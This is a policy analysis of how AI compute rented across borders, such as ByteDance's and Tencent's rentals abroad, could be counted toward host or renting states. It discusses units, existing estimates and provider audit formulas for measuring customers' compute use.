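# Counting rented AI compute toward the state that rents it

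## The host state, the provider and the renter

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need large numbers of specialised chips, and many rent them instead of buying them. The chips stay in a data centre, often in another country, and customers send work to them over the network. Most customers have little reason to care where the chips are, but governments that agreed to limit AI development would have to decide whether rented computing power ("compute") counts against the state where the chips are or the state whose company uses them. No agreement of this kind is in force, and few people have written about how one would treat rented chips.

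Several states can have a claim to the same compute, as a case from September 2026 shows. Nscale, a company headquartered in the UK, runs more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a data centre in Norway. The customer is Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese group that owns TikTok. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway*, reports that Spring brought in 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US share listing nonetheless do not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document describes Spring only as a significant customer.

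This compute counts toward Norway if location decides, Britain if the operator's nationality decides, Singapore if the signature on the contract decides, and China if ownership of the customer decides. Each rule is defensible, but a national count has to pick one and apply it everywhere.

### Who does what in a rental

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, describe a supply chain in which some companies design AI chips, others manufacture them, others deploy them to provide compute, and others again consume that compute to build or run AI systems. Renting puts the deploying and the consuming in different companies, and often in different countries. The following terms describe the arrangement:

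- The host state is the state on whose territory the chips stand.
- The owner holds legal title to the chips.
- The provider operates the chips and sells access to them.
- The renter, or customer, is the company that buys the access. The renting state is the state to which a count assigns that customer, either by the customer's own residence or by the headquarters of its ultimate parent.
- The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the customer's chain of ownership.

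In the Norwegian case, the renting state is therefore Singapore if judged by the renter's headquarters and China if judged by its ultimate parent's. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US export rule of November 2026 applies both tests, covering companies headquartered in China or certain other states and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them. Spring's address in Singapore does not exempt it.

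There are several kinds of compute provider. Lehdonvirta and colleagues distinguish government-funded supercomputing centres, private clusters that companies build for themselves, and public clouds, which sell to anyone on demand. The owner of a private cluster may also rent it to another company. Nscale is what the trade press calls a "neocloud", a newer kind of provider whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale says it operates both from data centres it owns and from "colocated" ones, where it uses space in someone else's building, so the provider and the building's owner may be separate parties.

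The provider often owns the chips, but ownership can be hard to determine. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a plan under which Aolani Cloud would formally own and operate 500 racks of 72 chips each in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, for ByteDance's use. Aolani told the Wall Street Journal that it was operating with roughly $100 million worth of hardware, and it was not clear who would pay for the rest. If ByteDance's money or commitments back the purchase, an inspector would learn little about who controls the machines from knowing that Aolani owns them.

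Intermediaries lengthen the chain further. Datasection, a company listed in Tokyo, planned to start running about 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips in July 2026 in a Sydney building owned by another firm, DigiCo. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that almost all of Datasection's existing AI infrastructure revenue comes from NauNau Japan, a Tokyo intermediary for a final customer that Datasection will not name. The Financial Times and other outlets have reported that this customer is the Chinese company Tencent, which Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied. Counting only as far as the first contract would assign this compute to Japan. Datasection describes the final customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers, so that customer could in principle rent the chips out again.

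### What the customer buys

The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. Data crosses the border in both directions but the chips do not, and for years this mattered in law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared able to "rent time on those chips in data centers elsewhere". The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*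 contrasts this route with earlier cases in which people physically moved chips from South-east Asia into China.

In practice a rental takes one of three forms, and Nscale's *The hyperscaler engineered for AI* lists products of each sort.

The simplest form of rental is the hourly instance. The customer picks a location and a type of chip, and within minutes can use a server containing one or more of those chips. The server may be "virtualised", meaning the provider's software divides a physical machine among customers, or "bare metal", meaning the customer gets the whole machine. When the customer shuts the instance down, billing stops and the chips become available to other customers. Customers of the large public clouds must choose the region where their work will run, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues note, so the provider at least knows the host state for every hour it sells.

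A laboratory that wants to train a large model usually needs thousands of chips with fast links between them, all available at once for months, so it reserves a cluster. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Tencent had agreed to lease about 100,000 chips from the US company Oracle, in several South-east Asian data centres, for five years. The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) gave the terms, including a price of about $7 billion with some 30% payable upfront, and added that Reuters could not verify them. A customer with exclusive use of a cluster for five years is much like an owner, except that the chips appear in another country's inventory. Nscale's business with ByteDance looks broadly similar. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described a plan to raise about $2.7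 billion for data centres that companies such as ByteDance would rent to train and operate their models.

The third form is access to a finished model. The customer sends a question or a document to a model already running on the provider's chips and gets the output back. The customer usually pays by the amount of text processed and never chooses a chip. It is much less obvious here that the customer is renting compute, although the provider's chips process its requests.

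### Stocks, flows and units

A count of chips is a stock, meaning a quantity on a particular date, such as 2,000 chips in Norway on 1 September. A count of use is a flow, meaning a quantity over a period, such as the work those chips did for Spring during September. A limit on the stock is a stock cap, and a limit on the flow is a use budget. The stock can rise without any rise in use, because an idle chip adds to the host state's stock but not to anyone's use.

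The units for amounts of computation and computing speed are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for operations per second. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, for instance, use "FLOPs" for operations, while the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers uses the clearer "Flop/s" for speed.

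The term "FLOP-hour", sometimes used in informal discussion of compute budgets, rests on a mistaken analogy with the kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt is a rate, so multiplying it by time gives an amount of energy. FLOP is already an amount, the number of operations found by multiplying speed by time, so multiplying it by hours again gives nothing useful. People who use the term mean either FLOP or chip-hours, the hours for which a customer had chips at its disposal.

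Chips differ in speed, so measuring chip-hours requires a standard chip, usually Nvidia's H100. A quantity of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e) is the number of H100s with the same total computing power. Here, a chip-hour means one H100e available to a customer for one hour. The customer pays for that hour whether or not it keeps the chip busy. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak output that the customer uses, and it is needed to convert chip-hours to FLOP.

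US export law uses a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 times 16, or 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. Including the bit length prevents a manufacturer from doubling a chip's rating by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

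The table converts between these units, rounding an H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers to 10^15 FLOP/s. A B200 is equivalent to more than two H100s, so the Norwegian cluster comes to at least 4,000 H100e.

| Chips (H100e) | TPP | Chip-hours in a day | FLOP in a day, at peak | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 24 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 32 years |
| 16 | 250,000 | 384 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2 years |
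| 750 (US threshold) | 12 million | 18,000 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 15 days |
| 4,000 (Norwegian cluster, roughly) | 63 million | 96,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3 days |

Real work takes longer, because no cluster runs at its peak for days on end. Another Nscale machine in Norway, a 2024 system with AMD chips at Glomfjord, has a theoretical peak of 12.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to TOP500. In the ranking's test it reached 7.4 × 10^15, about 60% of that. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which AI developers seldom need, so neither figure is a good guide to the machine's value for training models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that compute is less uniform than its units suggest, since a chip that excels at one type of task may do much worse at another. The H100-equivalent is a convention, so the parties to an agreement would have to settle its definition.

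### Counting by host and counting by renter

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed draft of an agreement to stop dangerous AI development, puts its limits on training runs and sites. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also limit chip stocks by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Judging by the table, this cap is so low because 16 chips at full speed could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years, or one year on 8-bit numbers. To make the limits checkable, states would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what the chips do.

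Even a scheme like this seems to need national totals, if only for bookkeeping. Checking for missing chips means adding up what every state declares and comparing the sum with what manufacturers have made, which works only if each chip is counted once. An agreement that let development continue at a limited pace would need the totals more directly, because two rival states that accept limits will each want to see the other's total, counted under the same rules as its own.

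In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose to measure a state's national power in AI partly by the total zettaFLOPS (billions of trillions of operations a second) available to it, and its sovereignty by the share of that total that comes from sovereign sources. They call both measures notional. Only the total includes compute obtained from abroad, so it is much larger than the sovereign part for a state that depends on foreign compute.

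A host-based count gives each state all the compute on its territory, whoever uses it. The best-known public counts work this way. TOP500 lists the Glomfjord machine under Norway. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the locations where six large cloud companies offered AI chips. They found 101, with 27 in China, 22 in the United States and none in Norway. They could not count the chips because the companies treat the number at each location as highly confidential. They care about territory because a state can enforce rules on machines inside its borders, while trying to enforce them on machines abroad is difficult and may provoke the other state.

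A renter-based count credits each state with the compute that its companies use over a period, wherever the chips are. Compute that foreign customers use therefore counts toward the renting state's total instead of the host state's.

Suppose that state A has 100,000 H100-equivalents on its territory and that its providers rent 40,000 of them, all year, to a laboratory from state C. State C has another 50,000 at home, and all the remaining chips in both states serve domestic companies. Counting by host gives A 100,000 and C 50,000. Counting by renter gives A 60,000 and C 90,000, so C has more. The total is 150,000 either way if both states use the same basis. If one counts by host and the other by renter, the 40,000 rented chips count twice or not at all.

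The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. If that is right and Chinese companies use all the compute located in China, the country's total would be about a third larger counted by renter than by host.

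## How much AI compute is rented across borders

Nobody publishes a total for the AI compute that companies rent across borders. The best-known public counts sort chips by location or owner, and neither method shows whether an American or a Chinese company is using an American-owned chip in Malaysia. The few other estimates are nearly all about Chinese companies. Their central figures for the foreign compute available to those companies range from 670,000 to just over one million H100e, out of about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The uncertainty in these figures is much larger than the differences between them.

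### Counts by location and by operator

The method that Lehdonvirta and colleagues used for their census of public clouds now feeds an official series by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The method, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, covers nine large cloud companies that together receive over 70% of the world's spending on public clouds. It records which types of AI chip each company offers in each "cloud region", a group of linked data centres in one area. The OECD now collects these data by querying the companies' interfaces automatically, then sorts each location into a tier by the best chip on offer there. Like the earlier census, its data do not show how many chips a location has, and the top tier runs from Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, to the B300. A location with a few hundred A100s therefore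 gets the same mark as one with 50,000 B300s.

The census covers services that anyone can buy on demand, so it may miss clusters that a provider builds for one customer. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found a single cloud region with AI chips in Malaysia, and the best chip there was the V100, a 2017 model. Malaysia has since become one of the main places where Chinese companies rent Nvidia's newest chips, often in clusters built for them. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a later count by the Oxford group found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips, in 33 countries. That count shows where AI chips are available but gives almost no information about volume.

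Lists of individual clusters come closer to measuring volume. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Such shares depend on which clusters researchers can find. *GPU Clusters*, a database of more than 500 clusters from the research organisation Epoch AI, covered only 10–20% of the world's total cluster performance in March 2025, though Epoch AI thought the distribution broadly representative. Epoch AI has since replaced it with records of just under 100 large data centres, with separate fields for the owner of the chips and for their users. At Abilene in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. These records could be used to count compute by both host and renter, but most of the sites are in the United States. The foreign ones include two DayOne facilities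 in Malaysia.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) sorts 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by the operator's nationality. Chinese companies operated 8% of them. Another 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment, had no identifiable operator. Public sources that don't show who operates these sites are unlikely to show who rents the machines inside.

### Counts by owner

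Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks down ownership of the world's leading AI chips by company. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the total computing power. Google alone owned the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total, equivalent to a little more than a million H100s.

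The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page states that the data track ownership, not usage. Forecasts of how much compute China will "acquire" in a year also leave out rentals if "acquire" means gaining ownership. Counting only owned chips suits a study of export controls, which restrict chip sales, but it can mislead anyone who wants to know how much compute Chinese developers can use. That total could grow quickly in a year when they buy very few chips.

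### Counts by user

A public series by user does exist, but it is new and covers five companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on 9 September, estimates the compute available to the following American developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main source of its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
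| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 30% of the chips sold, and the series assigns no user to the rest. Epoch AI intends to cover leading developers generally, but it had no figures for Chinese developers at launch. It also does not split a developer's compute by country, so the series does not show how much of the compute OpenAI rents is outside the United States. Epoch AI calls what it measures compute "use", but the figures are for the stock of chips assigned to each user on a given date. A use budget would need the amount of compute used over a period.

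*AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI uses from the company's statement that its computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. To convert power to chips, it assumes that the capacity OpenAI bought each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. Anyone estimating foreign rental would have to do something similar with worse information.

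As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services by the going price of a chip-hour. The two methods agree well for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e. For the end of 2024 they give 384,000 and 506,000, the second about a third higher. OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have disclosed its capacity in this way over several years, and Chinese companies that rent abroad disclose much less.

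### Estimates of Chinese companies' foreign compute

The widest range comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post of 22 May. Cassia King gets her upper bound by subtraction:

1. She starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to the end of 2025.
2. Taking away sales to China and to companies that do not sell cloud services leaves about 16 million.
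3. Taking away what the leading American AI developers use at cloud companies leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's remaining customers brings the capacity for commercial rent down to about 9 million.

Chinese companies could reach this figure only by renting every chip on the market, and King does not think they rent that much. The users of much of the capacity are unknown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. But ordinary businesses also rent AI chips, and nobody has subtracted their share from the unknown capacity.

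King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from journalists' reports and company announcements of rentals. She thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The bound could be too low because it includes only known deals. It could also be too high for a given date if some of the announced capacity is not yet running.

Her main claim is that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by over 60%. That percentage is consistent with dividing 670,000 rented H100e by the roughly 1.1 million that Chinese companies own, a number close to Epoch AI's ownership figure. If the base also includes smuggled chips and chips from more of the smaller Chinese chipmakers, China has about 1.8 million H100e at home, and the same rental adds about 37%.

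That larger base comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria published in the first half of 2026 in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Zakaria tries to count every chip available to China, grouped by how it was obtained.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
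| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Remote access is the largest item and the one Zakaria considers least certain. It makes up about 36% of the total, against the 24% that the Institute for Progress expected for the end of 2026. Zakaria lists known and suspected projects and gives each a range of possible sizes. The biggest unknown is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, drawn from tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered access. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range, many times over, and the spread of the resulting totals gives the estimate. The simulation combines the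 uncertainties properly, but the ranges and the multiplier are one analyst's judgement. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

Zakaria's million includes dedicated clusters that Chinese entities have built abroad, which are not rentals in the strict sense. Renter-based counting would also assign these clusters to China, so including them does no harm for that purpose. The unit also affects the result. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, so they understate chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slow arithmetic but a lot of memory bandwidth. Zakaria thinks the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. Since many of the chips in China are like the H20 and many of those abroad are Nvidia's fastest, the foreign share would probably be smaller in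 a unit that gave more weight to memory.

Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use the foreign chips for large training runs, because he thinks the distance causes delays. This seems wrong, since training depends on fast links among the chips inside a cluster, and the distance to the customer's office hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-east Asian data centres to train their latest models, and that a $1.2 billion deal gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. At Zakaria's rate of 2.5 H100e per B200, that is 37,500 H100e, so about 27 deals of this size would make up his estimate.

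### Whether demand can reveal the rental

If somebody could measure how much compute China's AI industry needs, subtracting the chips inside China would give the amount it rents. Nick Corvino raises this possibility in ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He arrived at 2.8 million H100e without seeing Zakaria's number. Zakaria takes the match as a hint that both estimates may be on the right track, while Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

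Corvino adds up workloads and estimates that running AI models for chatbots, business software, recommendations, video, surveillance and other uses keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, so at 55% utilisation the work requires the equivalent of about 431,000 installed H100s.

For training, he starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one model, adds half for under-reporting, and scales the result up across the country's laboratories to 298 million chip-hours a year. He assumes training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, which gives a pool of 128,000 chips. The two pools come to about 558,000 H100e. He calls this total the floor and divides it by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment, to get 2.8 million.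 A share of 30% would give 1.9 million, and 10% would give 5.6 million.

The last division is questionable because the floor already includes idle chips. Corvino's inputs imply that about 271,000 chips are working at any moment. Of these, 237,000 serve users and 34,000 do training, if the 298 million chip-hours are spread over a whole year. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half his figure. Corvino does not make this calculation, and he could answer that the 20% is the share of chips in service, with the rest in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. His text supports both readings. Either way, the agreement between the two articles depends on a percentage that he took from conversations and commonly quoted ranges.

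The subtraction therefore gives little information about how much compute China rents abroad. With the central figures, demand of 2.8 million chips less 1.8 million at home leaves one million, which agrees with Zakaria's estimate for remote access. But if the 20% becomes 30%, almost nothing is left, and if it becomes 10%, the remainder is 3.8 million. With the lower demand figure of 1.4 million, China would have more chips at home than it needs and no reason to rent any, which is inconsistent with the reported deals.

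Estimates of supply are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Using that median in place of Zakaria's 452,000 would cut the apparent rental by a fifth. A reader of Zakaria's article also pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1,590,000 petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit numbers.

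For now, both the evidence that Chinese companies rent compute abroad on a large scale and the best guess at the amount come from reports of particular deals. The demand estimate is compatible with a million H100e of rental, but also with none or several million.

### Renters from other countries

Many customers outside China also rent foreign chips, though Chinese companies get most of the attention because of American export controls. Most countries have no AI chips in any large public cloud, according to both the 2023 census and its successor, so developers there who rent from the large clouds must use chips abroad. There may be many of these developers renting a small amount of compute, but there seems to be no estimate of how many there are or how much they rent.

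American developers rent abroad too. OpenAI has agreed to use new data-centre capacity in Malaysia from a company called Firmus, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*. Malaysia hosts compute for leading AI companies from both the United States and China, and a host-based count would credit all of it to Malaysia. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost all rented, well above any central estimate for Chinese companies' foreign compute. Much of this is domestic, since the largest sites that Epoch AI links to the two companies are in Texas and Indiana.

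European developers probably depend on foreign chips more heavily. According to the Carnegie Endowment, all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less computing power than the one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic. A European company that wanted a cluster of that size would have to look abroad, most likely to the United States.

China is a host as well as a renter. DeepSeek has many users in other countries, and Corvino notes that their requests run on Chinese hardware. He includes this compute in his figure for Chinese demand, although the users are abroad.

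## Measuring the compute a customer consumes

Corvino had to guess what share of China's chips are working at any moment because outsiders cannot see into the data centres. But a provider charges for its chips, so it has records of which customer rented which ones and for how long. A renter-based count would depend on providers using those records to work out how much compute each customer consumed.

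### The audit formula

The clearest procedure comes from work on US export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose "compute provisioning audits", in which a cloud company works out how many FLOP it supplied to each customer and reports the figures twice a year to the US government or an accredited auditor. They wrote before the November 2026 rule. What they had in mind was a possible condition on foreign cloud companies that buy American chips, limiting how much compute those companies could sell to customers outside the United States. They class the audits as novel, meaning that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. The calculation for one customer is:

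FLOP = peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The numbers of chips and seconds come from allocation logs, which record the machines the provider assigned to each customer. Billing records give the same information separately, as chip-hours. The logs also identify the chip model, and the manufacturer's specification gives its peak speed. Utilisation comes from telemetry, the readings machines send to the provider's monitoring software.

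Some providers lack usable telemetry. Avellar and Grunewald would let them multiply the billed hours by a default utilisation, or infer utilisation from the electricity the chips drew. Finally, the provider adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours on the bill. This would reveal whether the usage log omits jobs the customer paid for, but not whether the provider falsified both the log and the bill.

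The method follows *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024), which distinguishes two kinds of estimate. A "theoretical" compute budget multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the time the customer had them and an assumed utilisation. An "empirical" budget replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements from the hardware. Providers can already produce the theoretical estimate from billing data.

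### From a cluster to a number

Avellar and Grunewald give no worked example, so suppose a customer rents chips with a combined TPP of 12 million, the threshold in the November 2026 rule, and keeps them for a year. That is about 758 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

Together these chips can do 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the customer could do at most about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. At 40% utilisation it would do about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

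The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The example cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months at its peak, just over 11 months at 45% utilisation and nearly 13 months at 40%. A difference of five percentage points in utilisation can therefore determine whether a year's rental exceeds the threshold.

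The comparison is rough because the EU threshold applies to the training of one model, however long it takes, while a use budget would add up everything a customer did in a period, including experiments and serving users. The customer's total is still informative because, as Heim and colleagues point out, it is an upper bound on any single job within it. The bound fails if the customer splits a model's training between providers, since no provider sees the whole. For this reason they want providers to estimate the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total operations. Providers could then identify a customer with enough chips to reach a threshold quickly, even if it switched providers before reaching it.

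Small differences in the inputs can change the result a lot. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. They do not state a peak speed in their example, so it is unclear where the difference comes from. The parties to an agreement that relied on this formula would need to publish the peak speed they assigned to every type of chip.

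### Four quantities in one contract

Avellar and Grunewald do not define "active" seconds, and the choice of definition can change the result severalfold. One contract produces at least four different quantities:

- Hours reserved are the hours for which the customer has a right to the chips.
- Hours allocated are those for which scheduling software has assigned the chips to a particular job.
- Hours running are those in which the job's program is computing.
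- Operations executed are the arithmetic the chips actually did.

Suppose the customer with 758 H100s allocates 90% of its reserved hours to jobs, programs run for 80% of the allocated hours, and the chips average 35% of peak speed while running. These percentages are invented but not unusual.

| Quantity | Amount in a year | FLOP, counting each hour at peak | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours reserved | 6.6 million chip-hours | 2.4 × 10^25 | Contract and invoices |
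| Hours allocated | 6.0 million chip-hours | 2.1 × 10^25 | Scheduler's logs |
| Hours running | 4.8 million chip-hours | 1.7 × 10^25 | Telemetry or power readings |
| Operations executed | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | – | Counters on the chips |

The largest figure is four times the smallest. A provider can also easily combine figures that don't belong together. If it measured 35% utilisation while programs were running and multiplied that by all the reserved hours, it would report 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 40% too much.

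Any provider can report reserved hours without knowing what the customer is doing. Heim and colleagues think customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing data. Cloud companies bill for on-demand machines in units as short as a second, and for reserved ones by the day or month. But the reported hours for a reserved cluster include any when the chips were idle.

Allocated hours are less widely available. If the provider runs the scheduler, it has the logs, but a customer that rents whole machines may divide them among its teams with its own software. Allocated hours are also a poor measure of how much computing the chips do. *Kant* (2025), a paper on scheduling software for large clusters, gives the example of a job that holds eight chips but does little computing because its data loads too slowly. The cluster then has a high allocation ratio but low utilisation. Requested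 times are an even worse guide. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that about 80% of jobs on a monitored cluster had run times significantly different from those their users had requested.

Records that the Chinese company Alibaba has published from its own clusters show how large the gap can be. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million job records and found that 52.7% had never become ready to run, although their machines had enough chips. When they replayed the jobs through a simple scheduler, such jobs held about 44% of the cluster's chips. Most of the records are small, short jobs that run finished models, and about 92% of training jobs did become ready. Allocated hours are therefore probably a better guide to compute use for a laboratory that mainly trains models than for a company with a mixture of small jobs.

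Reporting running hours requires a rule for when a program counts as running. Companies that serve rarely used models keep chips waiting for requests. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of such traffic and found that 47.8% of chip time was idle if a service counted as idle after 60 seconds without a request, and 52.6% if the limit was 30 seconds. Chips can also idle in the middle of a job, as *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) documents on an academic cluster and in simulations of commercial services.

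The number of operations executed comes closest to what people mean by consumption, but it is the hardest measure to obtain. The provider must read counters on the chips, which only some providers do. The counters don't show the customer's code or data, though Heim and colleagues warn that detailed readings could reveal something about the data.

A count of operations also includes wasted ones. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) excludes from productive time any work that a training job loses when it crashes and restarts from its last saved state, which suits a company trying to improve its software. A use budget would probably have to include the lost work, because an auditor could not easily tell a genuine crash from a faked one.

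### Utilisation in practice

Published utilisation figures differ greatly, partly because the word has more than one meaning. In Nvidia's monitoring tools, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was running any program. The audit formula needs the share of peak operations that the chip performed. A chip can show 100% utilisation in Nvidia's tools while performing a third of its peak operations.

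AI companies often quote model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations a model's mathematics requires divided by the number the chips could perform at peak speed. MFU excludes calculations that engineers repeat to save memory, so it can be lower than the share of peak operations the chips executed.

Surveys of ordinary business clusters report the lowest utilization. Zhang and Liao cite a 2026 survey by Cast AI, which sells software for reducing such waste, that found an average of 5% across more than 23,000 clusters. They also cite a 2025 academic review that put production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft and other companies at 25–50%. *DeepShare* (2026) quotes a similar range, 25–52%, and reports an average of 19.8% over one week on a university cluster of 219 older chips. Users there submitted jobs in daytime bursts that used up their group's quota, and the chips then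 stood idle until the next burst.

Figures for the largest developers are scarcer and come mostly from leaks. The Information reported that xAI's MFU was around 11% in recent weeks on about 500,000 Nvidia chips, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, puts Meta and Google at 43–46%. The companies may not have measured the same thing, and a few weeks at one company may not be typical. If the figures are comparable, xAI's 500,000 chips do about as much arithmetic as 122,000 chips would at 45%.

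This limits the usefulness of a default utilisation. A rule that assumed 40% for everyone would credit xAI with more than three times the operations it performed. Converting to FLOP would also add no information, because multiplying every customer's chip-hours by the same constant leaves their shares of the total unchanged. A budget in FLOP therefore differs from a budget in chip-hours only if somebody measures utilisation.

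Where measurements exist, the choice between the two units affects customers' incentives. A budget in chip-hours counts idle time, so it rewards companies for using efficient software, and the work done within the same budget can grow as software improves. A budget in measured FLOP does not count idle time, but it gives customers a reason to understate their utilisation.

### Different chips and number formats

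When a customer rents several types of chip, the simplest way to total the hours is to multiply the hours on each type by its TPP and divide by the H100's TPP. At Zakaria's rate, an hour on a B200 counts as 2.5 chip-hours.

The number format also affects the total, because an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. If the customer in the example trained entirely on 8-bit numbers, it would do about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, well above 10^25, on the same number of chips. Weighting each operation by its length in bits, as TPP does, removes the difference. A provider that works from chip-hours and peak speeds then doesn't need to know which format the customer used.

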